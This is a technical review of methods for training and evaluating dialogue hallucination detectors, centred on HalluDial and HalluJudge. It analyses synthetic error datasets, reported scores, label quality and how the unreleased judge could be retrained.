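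### Making hallucinations by damaging good replies

Human labels are expensive, and the alternative is to use software to alter presumably faithful replies to make them unfaithful. The software can track exactly which words it changed and so label individual tokens, which would take annotators much longer.

Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Path Hunter*, needed labels of this kind for a system that finds wrong names in a reply and replaces them. Their source is a knowledge graph, a collection of facts in three parts such as "*Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*, written by, Roald Dahl". They started from OpenDialKG, a dataset of conversations that rest on such facts, and damaged its replies in two ways:

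- In 60% of cases they replaced names with others of the same type, such as one person with another, making sure that the new name appeared neither in the nearby part of the graph nor in the conversation.
- In the other 40% they swapped subject and object. "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick" became "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo".

A classifier can learn to spot many of the swaps from the sentence alone, without a source. For example, a sentence saying that someone wrote Becca Fitzpatrick must be wrong, because she is a person. The swaps are also more common in the training data than in real output. When human annotators read 1,500 responses from a GPT-2 model, they found errors that misused names from the graph in at most 30% of the hallucinated responses, whichever decoding method was used.

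The undamaged replies are a bigger problem. Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the responses in OpenDialKG mention names that neither the conversation nor the immediate graph supports. These responses count as clean in the training set, so the classifier learns to accept many of the errors it is supposed to find.

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, used the same conversations but inserted errors that were harder to notice. They defined eight types of error. In their example, the correct name is Christopher Nolan, and a replacement from outside the graph can be "soft" (Steven Spielberg), "hard" (Joe Biden) or "grouped" (Warner Bros., which also changes the type of entity). Other types put a related name from inside the graph in the wrong place, repeat a name from earlier in the conversation, or add errors to the earlier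 turns too. A search engine picks the replacements by comparing the facts attached to each name.

The soft replacements from outside the graph were the most common error in real GPT-2 responses, appearing in 9% to 16% of them, and the hardest to detect. Classifiers trained and tested on this type reached an F1 of 74.8, compared with 87 to 91 for the other seven types. Tests that swap in random names will therefore overstate a judge's performance.

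Das and colleagues then tested several classifiers on 500 examples that people had checked, 300 damaged by software and 200 generated by GPT-2. Classifiers trained on their mixed datasets had F1 scores between 90 and 94. One trained with *Neural Path Hunter*'s two kinds of damage scored 83.8, and one trained on FaithDial scored 22.1. This comparison favours their method, because 300 of the 500 examples came from the same software as their training data, and because FaithDial's snippets are sentences rather than three-part facts. They don't report separate scores for the 200 GPT-2 responses.

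Their classifiers also did poorly in the other direction, with a best F1 of 71.4 on FaithDial and 55.1 on BEGIN. Das and colleagues report that these scores are 10 and 6 points below those of a classifier trained on MNLI, but the MNLI figures are accuracies from Dziri and colleagues' table, so the gaps compare F1 with accuracy. Either way, the results don't support the paper's conclusion that its models "generalize well".

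Name swaps also leave out personal remarks, which are very common among hallucinations in dialogue. For example, replacing one film director's name with another's can't produce "I absolutely love to surf".

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) corrupted replies without relying on names. Its detector has to work on unfinished text because it guides a language model during writing. It scores possible continuations, and a search procedure favours those that seem supported. In the training data, every token before the first hallucinated one is labelled 1, and every token from there on is labelled 0. If a reply defines surfing correctly and then claims to love it, the definition gets 1s and the rest gets 0s. An older method gave every token the label of the whole reply, so it treated harmless opening words in a hallucinated reply as evidence of hallucination.

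For dialogue, half of their hallucinated examples are ordinary replies paired with the wrong snippet. They made the other half by cutting replies off at random points and having a language model finish them at a high temperature, which makes unlikely words more frequent.

Pairing replies with the wrong snippet removes FaithCritic's style problem, since the same words can appear with either label. But a random snippet is usually about a different topic, so a classifier can succeed by checking whether the topics match and may never learn to detect a wrong date in an otherwise accurate reply. The high-temperature endings are closer to real errors, though a classifier could identify them by their odd wording. They also require the opening words to be faithful, and many would not be in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where most replies contain unsupported content.

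### Newer small classifiers

Yamada and Arase (2025), in *Light-Weight Hallucination Detection using Contrastive Learning for Conditional Text Generation*, kept the FaithCritic recipe but added a second loss. They used RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights, and trained it on groups of three texts: a source *a*, a faithful output *g*⁺ and a hallucinated output *g*⁻. The model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the extra loss depends on the distances *d* between these lists:

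L_triplet = max(0, α + *d*(*a*, *g*⁺) − *d*(*a*, *g*⁻))

The distance is one minus the cosine similarity, so it is 0 for lists that point in the same direction and 2 for opposite ones. Yamada and Arase set the margin α to 1.0, so the loss reaches zero only when the hallucinated output is at least 1.0 further from the source than the faithful one. They add this loss to the ordinary cross-entropy loss during training, but the trained judge only classifies.

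The data came from RAGTruth, in which six language models responded to the same requests and people marked the unsupported passages. The tasks are question answering, describing structured data and summarising news, not dialogue.

| Judge | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, cross-entropy only | 78.3 | 58.2 | 66.8 | 0.01 |
| RoBERTa-base with the extra loss | 59.8 | 83.1 | 69.5 | 0.03 |
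| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.3 | 57.3 | 68.8 | 2.01 |

The extra loss raised F1 by 2.7 points but mainly changed the kind of error. The judge caught many more hallucinations but also raised many more false alarms, and lowering the plain classifier's threshold might have had some of the same effect. With Phi-3.5-mini, a model about 30 times as large, the extra loss added only 0.1 points. On summaries, RoBERTa with the extra loss reached an F1 of 41.4, compared with 63.6 for GPT-4o. The question-answering scores contain a mistake. The reported precision of 62.7 and sensitivity of 88.7 imply an F1 of 73.5, but the paper gives 60.4.

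The 0.7-point lead over GPT-4o, a model from 2024, also matters less now. The error rates that Liu and colleagues measured for the newer gpt-6-sol on the same three kinds of task correspond to an F1 of about 76. The small classifier's remaining advantage is that it costs very little to run.

F1 also varied with the model that wrote the text. It was between 69 and 80 for three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, but 17 for GPT-3.5 and 16 for GPT-4. The two GPT models hallucinated rarely, producing 74 of the 901 hallucinated test outputs, and a low base rate lowers F1. GPT-4o's scores as a judge fell by about as much on their text, so the drop probably isn't specific to the small classifier. The overall F1 is therefore a poor guide to how the judge would perform on a better chatbot.

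FaithDial's data would suit this method, since they already contain a snippet, a hallucinated reply and a faithful one. But the extra loss would also push apart the writing styles of the two replies.

Rathore, Aneesh and Singh (2026), in *Temporal Graph Network*, did the opposite of FaithCritic and used the conversation without any snippet. They worked with DiaHalu, which labels whole dialogues. Each turn becomes a point in a graph, represented by a list of numbers from a small sentence model. One kind of link joins consecutive turns, and another joins turns that mention the same person or thing, however far apart. The model passes information between linked turns, computes a weighted average of all the turns, and assigns the dialogue to one of six classes, "factual" or one of DiaHalu's five problems.

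If the five problems count as one class, the different versions of this model had an accuracy between 58% and 62%, averaged over 25 runs, and an F1 between 0.53 and 0.58. The baseline, an earlier graph method, had an accuracy of only 43% but a higher F1, 0.60. This combination is possible only if the baseline correctly passed fewer than 1% of the dialogues, so it flagged almost everything. It also implies that at most 57% of the dialogues are factual. A judge that passes every dialogue could therefore be up to 57% accurate, only about 5 points below the best version of the new model.

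The standard version had an F1 of 0.02 for incoherence, even though links between turns ought to help most with speakers who contradict themselves. Its F1 for irrelevance was zero. Both labels have very few examples in DiaHalu. Among the types of problem, it scored highest on reasoning errors, at 0.66. DiaHalu uses that label only in dialogues about mathematics, so part of this score may come from recognising the subject.

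## Training a language model to judge and explain

FaithCritic returns only a label, whereas HalluJudge also explains its verdicts. Luo and colleagues trained HalluJudge on tens of thousands of explanations written by GPT-4. It beat every version of GPT-4 they tried on the HalluDial test set, but its whole lead came from hallucinations that GPT-4 had been told to write. It appears to have missed about four in five of the hallucinations that models produced when answering normally.

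### Ordinary replies, labelled by GPT-4

HalluDial takes its snippets and conversations from 4,094 FaithDial dialogues, in which the wizard replies 18,357 times. Luo and colleagues had five chat models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, two sizes of Vicuna, Llama-2-70B-chat and GPT-3.5-turbo) write the reply at each of these turns. The prompt asked for a single reply of at most 80 words and told the models not to make claims that the snippet and the conversation couldn't support, so any unsupported content in the replies is spontaneous hallucination.

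GPT-4 labelled all 91,785 replies. For each one, it received a definition of hallucination, three worked examples, the snippet, the history and the reply. Luo and colleagues also included FaithDial's own reply for that turn as an example of a faithful answer, to make the labels more reliable. If GPT-4 found a hallucination, it had to identify the hallucinated segment and give a reason. It flagged 21,706 replies (23.65%).

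Luo and colleagues report no comparison of these labels with human ones. In their data sheet for HalluDial, they answer "No" to a question about errors and noise in the dataset, adding that widely used language models generated the data automatically. Elsewhere they concede that the dataset may inherit biases from those models.

### Hallucinations written to order

GPT-4 also wrote 36,714 induced hallucinations, two for every turn. For one prompt it had to write a reply that contradicts the snippet, and for the other a reply containing a claim that could not be verified from it. In the sample for the second prompt, the snippet dates wide use of the internet to 1995, and the reply adds that a breakthrough in optical fibre made the network much faster that year. GPT-4 was again shown FaithDial's reply, and had to match its tone and style and exceed its length by no more than six words. It wrote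 the location and the reason along with each reply, so these examples needed no separate labelling.

Luo and colleagues combined these with 18,357 faithful replies from FaithDial. If FaithDial's measured error rate of about one in eighteen holds for those replies, roughly 1,000 of them contain something unsupported.

| | Spontaneous | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the hallucinated replies | Five chat models | GPT-4 |
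| Author of the faithful replies | The same five models | People |
| Basis of the label | GPT-4's reading of the reply | How the reply came about |
| Hallucinated replies | 21,706 | 36,714 |
| Faithful replies | 70,079 | 18,357 |
| Base rate | 23.65% | 66.7% |

The induced set is meant to simulate disinformation, where somebody asks a model to mislead. It makes up 63% of the hallucinated replies in HalluDial, so it strongly influences any score for the whole dataset. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination benchmarks differ, warns that performance on deliberately induced errors does not necessarily transfer to naturally occurring ones. HalluDial contains both kinds, so it can be used to check whether HalluJudge's performance transfers.

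### From a labelled reply to a trained judge

The code repository that Luo and colleagues published includes a complete training example. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Snippet | A wider audience came online only in 1995, when restrictions on commercial traffic ended |
| History | The user remembers when access was rare and asks what else the bot can say |
| Response | Homes and businesses worldwide had wide access by the late 1980s |
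| Target: label | "Yes." |
| Target: location | "widely accessed at homes and businesses across the globe by the late 1980s" |
| Target: reason | Broad use came only in 1995, with commercial traffic |

The judge receives the snippet, history and response as input and must write the three parts of the target as one short paragraph. For a faithful response, the correct judgement is "No".

HalluJudge started as Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta with 7 billion weights, about 20 times as many as FaithCritic. Llama-2-7B writes one token at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Fine-tuning shows it the input followed by the correct target and changes the weights to make each token of the target more probable. The usual loss is

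L = −(1/*T*) Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where *x* is the input, *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the target and *T* is the target's length. This is the same cross-entropy as in a classifier, except that the model chooses among thousands of tokens at every step instead of between two labels once.

HalluJudge writes "Yes" or "No" before its explanation, so the explanation can't influence the verdict. In hallucinated examples, this loss gives that first word no more weight than any other word in the target, so much of the training goes into phrasing explanations the way GPT-4 does.

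### Scores on the test set

Luo and colleagues trained HalluJudge on 60% of HalluDial and tested it on the rest. It reached a macro F1 of 84.92, compared with 80.16 for the best version of GPT-4, the January 2024 preview GPT-4-0125. GPT-4-1106, the version that had labelled the data, scored 76.39. The GPT-4 models were prompted with the definition but no examples, while HalluJudge had trained on about 88,000 examples with the same kind of labels used in the test.

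Most of the test snippets probably also appeared in the model's training data. The released training file contains 55,071 spontaneous replies, which isn't a multiple of five, so the split didn't keep every turn's five replies together. If the split assigned each reply at random, more than 97% of the spontaneous test replies share their snippet and conversation with at least one training example.

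An appendix gives separate scores for the two sets, and the ranking changes there. The last two columns below are not in the paper but are calculated from its figures, using a method explained in the next part.

| Judge | Macro F1, induced | Macro F1, spontaneous | Sensitivity, spontaneous | Specificity, spontaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluJudge | 98.05 | 58.60 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-4-0125 | 80.51 | 72.18 | 46% | 94% |
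| GPT-4o | 78.75 | 70.74 | 45% | 92% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 74.93 | 69.25 | 37% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.49 | 53.46 | 12% | 97% |

HalluJudge scores more than 10 points below every version of GPT-4 on spontaneous hallucinations. It comes first overall only because it makes almost no mistakes on the induced set.

### How many spontaneous hallucinations it misses

A macro F1 of 58.60 is hard to interpret by itself, but Luo and colleagues also report an accuracy of 79.42% and an average recall of 58.26% on the spontaneous replies. These two figures are enough to calculate the sensitivity *s* and the specificity *c*.

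Average recall is the mean of the recall on hallucinated replies, which is *s*, and the recall on faithful ones, which is *c*:

(*s* + *c*) / 2 = 0.5826, so *c* = 1.1652 − *s*

Accuracy weights the same two rates by how common each class is. The base rate is 21,706 / 91,785 = 0.2365, so

0.2365 *s* + 0.7635 *c* = 0.7942

Replacing *c* in the second equation gives

0.8896 − 0.5270 *s* = 0.7942

The solution is *s* = 0.181 and *c* = 0.984, so HalluJudge flags about 18% of the hallucinated replies and passes about 98% of the faithful ones.

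The reported macro F1 provides a check on these rates. In 1,000 spontaneous replies, they correspond to 43 hallucinations caught, 194 missed and 12 false alarms. The F1 scores for the two classes are then 29.4 and 88.0, which average 58.7, close to the reported 58.60. Average precision matches less closely, at 78.7 against the reported 80.05. A slightly higher base rate in the test split, 23.8%, would close nearly all of that gap and change neither calculated rate by more than half a point. The published scores are averages over three training runs, so the calculated rates describe a typical run rather than any particular one.

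A judge that passed every spontaneous reply would be 76% accurate, 3 points below HalluJudge's 79%. HalluJudge's average recall, or balanced accuracy, is 58%, compared with 50% for such a judge. The same calculation for the induced set, where two thirds of the replies are hallucinated, gives a sensitivity of about 98% and a specificity above 99%.

These results measure agreement with GPT-4's labels, not with human labels. If many of GPT-4's labels are wrong, HalluJudge could be more or less accurate than the results suggest. The hallucination rates that Luo and colleagues published come from this judge's verdicts on ordinary replies, which it rarely flags.

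### Who wrote the reply

The gap most likely comes from a shortcut in the induced set. GPT-4 wrote every hallucinated reply and people wrote every faithful one, so a judge can get the label right by recognising the author. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs* (Smith et al., 2025), a classifier that only counted words identified human writing among texts from language models with an F1 of 0.99. Recognising the author is probably harder here, because chat replies are short and GPT-4 was instructed to imitate the human style, but some of its habits may have survived. The false reply about the internet in the late 1980s ends with "actually", and so does the first sentence of another published example, which wrongly calls Chicago "quite small". Two examples prove little, but a judge trained on tens of thousands of replies can pick up much fainter patterns.

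The shortcut is useless on spontaneous replies, because the same five models wrote both classes. It may even do harm. Spontaneous replies could run to 80 words, while induced ones had to stay close to a human reply of about 20 tokens, so a judge can often tell the two sets apart by length alone. Only about a quarter of the spontaneous replies are hallucinated, so a judge that has learned little about support will do best by answering "No" to almost all of them, which is roughly what HalluJudge does.

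If this is right, HalluJudge's probabilities may distinguish hallucinated replies from faithful ones better than its verdicts do. It writes "No" whenever "No" is the more probable word, but the probability of "Yes" could still be higher for hallucinated replies than for faithful ones. Someone who retrains the judge can read that probability and choose a threshold below 50%.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap. A detector fine-tuned on HaluEval, a benchmark whose hallucinations ChatGPT was prompted to write, reached an F1 of 99.6% there. On two datasets of naturally occurring hallucinations, the same method got 66% to 69%. Hallucinations are less common in the natural datasets, which also lowers F1, but that can't explain a drop of 30 points from a nearly perfect score.

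Chundru and Biswas (2026), in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, came close to testing for the shortcut directly. They trained a small classifier on HaluEval, then removed the source text from the test examples. Overall F1 fell from 0.91 to 0.82, which they take as confirmation that the classifier compares responses with their sources. For summaries this is convincing, since F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.73. For dialogue it fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, on a balanced test set where flagging every reply would score 0.67. The classifier therefore detected unsupported replies nearly as well without the source text.

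The shortcut is probably only part of the explanation, because induced hallucinations are also easier to detect. GPT-4-0125 was not trained on HalluDial, so it could not have learned from it who wrote each response, yet its sensitivity rises from 46% on spontaneous hallucinations to about 76% on induced ones. Half of the induced hallucinations contradict their snippets outright, whereas BEGIN's annotators found very few contradictions in ordinary replies. But HalluJudge's sensitivity rises far more, from 18% to 98%, and the additional increase has to come from something it learned in training.

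There is also evidence that artificial errors can be good training data. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) told a language model to insert false claims into human-written reviews of scientific papers by rewriting single sentences while preserving the reviewer's style. A detector trained only on this data found every hallucination that experts had marked in authentic reviews. This result doesn't measure false alarms, and peer reviews are very different from chat, but it suggests that the problem with HalluDial's induced set is how its two classes differ, not the use of artificial errors.

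### Labels that depend on a reference answer

When GPT-4 labelled the spontaneous replies, its input included FaithDial's reply. HalluJudge's input never includes that reply, so some labels may depend on information that the judge doesn't have.

GPT-4-1106's own score suggests that the labels depend heavily on the conditions under which they were produced. When Luo and colleagues tested it as a prompted judge, it flagged only 37% of the replies it had earlier labelled as hallucinated. The kappa between its verdicts and its earlier labels, calculated from the same published figures, is about 0.40. The labelling prompt had included the reference answer and three worked examples and had asked for reasons, while the test prompt did none of these. But if GPT-4 can't reproduce the labels from the snippet and the conversation, a much smaller model is unlikely to.

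Having a second reply to compare with seems to make the task easier for GPT-4. In a side experiment with the induced set, Luo and colleagues showed GPT-4-1106 a hallucinated and a faithful reply together and asked which was hallucinated. It was right 88.2% of the time, compared with a balanced accuracy of 81% on single replies. The comparison isn't exact, because the paired question revealed that one of the replies was hallucinated. Small models gained nothing from the second reply, and Vicuna-7B almost always chose whichever came first.

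It is unclear whether the reference made the labels better or worse. It could help GPT-4 notice errors, but it could also lead GPT-4 to flag a reply merely for differing from the reference, for instance by using a part of the snippet that FaithDial's annotator left out.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, found an error of this kind in question answering. They collected human labels of factual correctness for 900 answers and compared them with the labels from several automatic methods. Methods that required the short reference answer to support everything in a response tended to flag correct answers for adding true details. Prompting the judge to assess factual correctness reduced this bias for most combinations of judge and answering model. Dialogue judges apply a different criterion, under which a true detail missing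 from the snippet is a hallucination. The two cases are similar only in that a reference answer usually contains less than a good response is allowed to say.

A few hundred human labels would show which effect is larger. Annotators would label a random sample of spontaneous replies after reading the snippet and the history but not the reference. Their labels could be used to check both GPT-4's labels and HalluJudge's verdicts.

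### Whether a larger model would help

Another explanation for HalluJudge's weakness on spontaneous hallucinations, offered by Luo and colleagues, is its relatively small size. Their results give this some support, because GPT-3.5-turbo finds far fewer of these hallucinations than the GPT-4 versions do. But Llama-2-70B-chat, with ten times as many weights as HalluJudge, had a macro F1 of only 53.11 on them as a prompted judge. Size also doesn't explain why HalluJudge, with its 7 billion weights, gets nearly everything right on the induced set.

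Results from other judges are mixed. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to detect and explain hallucinations in several datasets. The model was 80.6% accurate on HaluEval's dialogues but only 58.8% on FaithDial's, although its training data included both. FaithCritic, with about one twentieth as many weights, reached 86.5% on a test set made from FaithDial's labels and rewrites. The two test sets aren't identical, and FaithCritic may have benefited from a shortcut of its own. Still, a small model can evidently match human labels when it trains on enough of them.

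Luo and colleagues do not report two obvious experiments: training a larger model on the same data, and training Llama-2-7B on the spontaneous replies alone. If the larger model stayed near 18% sensitivity and Llama-2-7B improved, the problem would be the data.

### Whether the explanations are right

Two people and GPT-4o assessed HalluJudge's explanations. They read the cases that a judge had flagged in a sample of 850 and decided whether the location and reason it gave for the hallucination were accurate. HalluJudge scored 93.65%, compared with 89.41% for GPT-4-1106 and 83.41% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The raters' average kappa was 0.902.

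These scores are good, but they leave out the hallucinations the judge missed, which have no explanations to assess. Judging by the sensitivities above, nearly nine in ten of HalluJudge's flags on the test set fall on induced replies. Unless Luo and colleagues balanced the sample, the 93.65% mostly concerns errors that GPT-4 wrote to be wrong in one definite way. They also measured how much wording the explanations share with GPT-4's originals. HalluJudge came first on two of the three measures, but these largely test how well it imitates GPT-4's phrasing.

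Other projects check the explanations before training on them. Lee and colleagues had Llama 3 70B explain existing labels, and kept an example only if the model's stated verdict matched the label. The verdicts in usable output matched 98.3% of the time, although the same model was only 47.9% accurate when it judged FaithDial's replies unaided. The model was probably shown the correct labels, in which case a matching verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. *FaithLens* (2025) trains on filtered synthetic explanations, then adds reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good output. The reward depends on the explanation's quality as well as the verdict.

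People can also check the verdicts. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) trains a judge called OlaMind-Hall-Judge in rounds. A person reviews each response that the current judge flags, and either confirms the hallucination and writes a short reason or marks it as a false alarm. The false alarms become difficult faithful examples for the next round. Strong language models check the responses that the judge passes, and no person reads them. This saves effort, but a hallucination that both the judge and the language models miss enters the training data as a faithful response. With a first judge like HalluJudge, most spontaneous hallucinations would be caught only if the language models flagged them.

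### A recipe from 2026

In *K-FinHallu*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a judge for Korean financial chatbots that answer from passages retrieved by a search system. Their training method differs from HalluJudge's in ways relevant to both the shortcut and the order of the target.

GPT-4o first played both the user and the assistant to produce faithful conversations based on real financial documents. It then made small edits to create hallucinations, such as changing an interest rate or replacing one type of loan with another. Because GPT-4o wrote both the faithful and hallucinated replies, and they share most of their words, a judge can learn much less from style. Some examples keep the reply unchanged but replace the source passages with similar ones that don't contain the answer. This turns a faithful reply into a hallucinated one, so a judge can only determine the label by checking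 the reply against the passages.

A language model filtered the results, and 2,624 training examples remained, half of them hallucinated. That is about 3% of the number HalluJudge trained on. The judge assigns one of four classes:

- **Faithful answer**: the passages support the reply.
- **Hallucination**: the reply contradicts the passages or the conversation, adds something unsupported, misses the question, or answers when the passages contain no answer.
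- **False refusal**: the assistant declines to answer although the passages contain the answer.
- **True refusal**: the assistant declines, and the passages indeed don't contain it.

Cho and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each weight matrix *W*:

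*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*) *BA*

*B* is a tall, narrow matrix with *r* columns, and *A* is a short, wide one with *r* rows. Cho and colleagues used *r* = 8 and α = 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, setting *r* to 8 means training about 65,500 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Three passes over the data took about four hours on eight graphics cards.

They trained two versions, one that outputs only the class and one that writes a rationale first. The rationale follows a fixed template that states whether the passages contain the answer, quotes the evidence if they do, and then assesses the reply. Unlike HalluJudge, the second version writes its reasoning before its verdict, so the reasoning can affect the verdict.

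| Judge | Faithful answer | Hallucination | False refusal | True refusal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 98.6% | 44.6% | 50.0% | 48.1% | 68.8% |
| Trained on classes only | 98.3% | 76.4% | 17.3% | 69.2% | 82.2% |
| Trained with rationales | 97.2% | 86.4% | 65.4% | 84.6% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 96.9% | 81.0% | 90.4% | 34.6% | 85.5% |

Each figure is the share of that class that the judge labelled correctly. Training on class labels alone raised overall accuracy by 13.4 points, and adding rationales raised it by another 7.4. With rationales, the 8-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-5, the best of the prompted judges. Without them, the trained model found only 9 of the 52 false refusals in the test set, down from 26 before training. To recognise a false refusal, a judge has to establish that the passages contain an answer, and the rationale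 makes it look for that answer before choosing a label.

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of reasoning before the verdict, because the rationales also quote the exact evidence from the source documents, which gave this version more information in training. The rationales are less useful as explanations than HalluJudge's. For a hallucination, the template only labels the reply inappropriate, without identifying the words that are wrong.

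The test hallucinations are also mostly artificial, so the 89.6% should be compared with HalluJudge's score on induced replies, not its 58.60. Cho and colleagues took more care with their test set than Luo and colleagues did. People reviewed every test example, the documents came from different institutions than the training documents, and a second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, created some of the errors. As a prompted judge, GPT-5 caught 85% of the errors made with GPT-4o but 70% of those made with Gemini, averaged over the error types. There are no separate figures for the fine-tuned judge, which was trained only on GPT-4o's errors, so its detection rate might drop more on Gemini's.

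The mix of errors in real use also differs from the mix in the test set. Experts confirmed 224 hallucinations in a field test of a deployed financial chatbot. Contradictions made up 20% of these, compared with 39% in the test set. Unsupported additions made up 37%, compared with 19%, and answers given without any evidence in the passages made up 29%, compared with 10%. Cho and colleagues don't report how many of the 224 their judge would have caught, and outsiders can't check because the conversations are private.

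## Retraining a judge whose weights were not released

Anyone who wants HalluJudge's verdicts on new dialogues has to train the judge again. Luo and colleagues released HalluDial's data, its training and test files, and some scripts for testing other models in a public repository. As of March 2026, the repository provided no weights for HalluJudge and documented no training script. No published study appears to describe retraining the judge and comparing the result with the original.

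A good copy would share the original's faults, including missing roughly four in five spontaneous hallucinations. The main reason to make one is to compare a new chatbot's hallucination rate with those Luo and colleagues published. Someone who just needs a judge would do better to fix the training data and then train a newer model on it.

### Looking for the weights

The easiest step is to write to Luo and colleagues, who promise a contact address in their data sheet. An online search turns up two things that could be mistaken for HalluJudge. One is a general judge model from FlagEval, the account that hosts HalluDial on Hugging Face. It has seven files, the first of which is 9.82 GB, whereas HalluJudge would fit in two files of that size, since Llama-2-7B has about 6.7 billion weights, which take up 13.5 GB at two bytes each. The other, *HalluJudge* (2026), has the same name but checks whether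 comments on computer code match the changes they describe.

At least one other group has reported HalluJudge scores. In *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) compared eleven ways of choosing a chatbot's next word and scored the replies with both FaithCritic and HalluJudge. In the main text, they cite Luo and colleagues for HalluJudge but don't say whose weights they ran.

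We can't tell from the published numbers whether the two groups used the same judge. For Llama-2-7B-chat on HalluDial's conversations, Luo and colleagues report that HalluJudge flagged 10.87% of replies. They sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged. For the same model and dataset, Yang and colleagues report that HalluJudge passed 79.0% of replies, and so flagged 21.0%. They used nucleus sampling, which excludes the least likely words and so should, if anything, produce fewer hallucinations. The gap could be due to a different judge or to differences in how the two groups prompted the chatbot.

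### The recipe

Luo and colleagues describe the training in one paragraph of an appendix.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B |
| Hardware | Eight NVIDIA A800 graphics cards with 80 GB of memory each |
| Examples per card at each step | 1 |
| Longest sequence | 1,280 tokens |
| Optimiser | AdamW |
| Highest learning rate | 0.00003 |
| Schedule | Warm-up over 3% of steps, cosine |
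| Passes over the data | 2 |
| Number format | 16-bit (bfloat16) |
| Split | Random, 60% training and 40% test |
| Runs | 3 random seeds, scores averaged |

The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. A random seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator, which here sets at least the order of the training examples.

The two training files contain 55,071 spontaneous and 33,042 induced examples, 88,113 in total. Eight cards with one example each process eight per step, so one pass takes 11,015 steps and the whole training 22,030. The learning rate rises for the first 661 steps and then follows half a cosine wave down to zero, in the usual form of this schedule:

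rate(*t*) = 0.00003 × ½ [1 + cos(π (*t* − 661) / (22,030 − 661))]

At one second per step, a run would take about six hours. These figures assume that the weights change after every eight examples. Training programs can instead add up the errors from several steps before changing the weights, which makes the batches larger and the updates fewer. Luo and colleagues don't mention whether theirs did.

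They leave several other choices open:

- **Base or chat model.** Meta released Llama-2-7B in a plain version and one tuned for conversation. Luo and colleagues write "Llama-2-7B-chat" when they test the tuned version as a competitor, so the plain one is the better guess.
- **All weights or a small correction.** They don't mention LoRA, and the learning rate is typical of training every weight. AdamW then usually needs about 16 bytes per weight, or 108 GB, which is more than one of the cards holds. The training program would have had to divide this among the cards.
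- **The prompt.** The appendices contain the prompts for GPT-4 and the other models but none for HalluJudge. The detection prompt asks for only "Yes" or "No", which doesn't fit HalluJudge's longer output. The prompt for locating and explaining hallucinations fits the output but includes three worked examples, which a trained judge shouldn't need.
- **Reading the verdict.** They don't state whether HalluJudge always writes its most probable word or samples, or how they count an output that starts with neither "Yes" nor "No".
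- **Choosing the final version.** HalluDial has no validation file, so someone who wants to compare prompts or settings should set aside part of the training file for it. Choosing by test scores would make those scores too flattering.

### How the loss can move the threshold

The most important gap may be which tokens count in the loss and how the program averages them, because the correct outputs vary widely in length. Annotations in HalluDial average 25.26 words, and 39.8% of the responses are hallucinated. If the annotation for a faithful response is the single word "No", those for hallucinated responses must average about 62 words, or roughly 80 tokens. This fits the published samples, which are about 45 to 65 words long.

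A common training setup computes the loss only on output tokens and averages it over each card's batch. With one example per card, the word "Yes" has a weight of about *w*_Y = 1/80, because its example has about 80 output tokens. The word "No" is followed only by an end-of-text marker, so its weight is about *w*_N = 1/2.

Suppose a share π of the responses that look alike to the judge are hallucinated. The loss on the first word is

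−π *w*_Y log *p* − (1 − π) *w*_N log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability that the judge gives to "Yes". This is lowest at

*p* = π *w*_Y / (π *w*_Y + (1 − π) *w*_N)

"Yes" becomes the more probable word only when *p* exceeds one half, which requires π / (1 − π) to exceed *w*_N / *w*_Y, or 40, so π must be above 97.6%. A judge trained this way would flag a response only when it was almost certain.

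The threshold changes if the loss also covers the input. With an input of 250 tokens, the two weights become 1/330 and 1/252, and the judge answers "Yes" once π passes 57%. Averaging over all the output tokens in the batch of eight, instead of within each example, would bring the threshold close to 50%. Two people could therefore follow every setting in the table and train judges with very different sensitivity.

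This could partly explain why HalluJudge misses so many spontaneous hallucinations, but its published scores are evidence against the strongest version of the idea. If the threshold were 97.6% and the judge's probabilities were accurate, at least 97.6% of its flags on spontaneous replies should agree with GPT-4's labels, but only about 78% do. Either Luo and colleagues' program weighted the tokens differently, or the judge was badly overconfident.

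Training one copy each way would show which comes closer to the published scores. With enough variants, though, one will match by luck, so it helps to set aside one published result and use it only to check the final choice.

### Conversations that appear in both files

Most spontaneous test responses share their snippet and history with spontaneous training examples, and the induced examples add to the overlap. Each turn has five spontaneous and three induced-set responses, so any test response shares its turn with seven others. If the split assigned each response at random, the chance that all seven also landed in the test files is 0.4⁷, or 0.16%.

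Luo and colleagues describe the split as random, but it may not have been fully random. The spontaneous training file contains exactly three times as many responses as there are turns, 55,071 against 18,357. A random 60% of the five replies per turn would give this count, but so would putting all the replies from three of the five models in the training file and all those from the other two in the test file. The documented fields in the data files don't include the name of the model that wrote each response, so they don't show which split was used. A split by model would be a harder test, because the judge would be tested on replies from models it had not seen in training.

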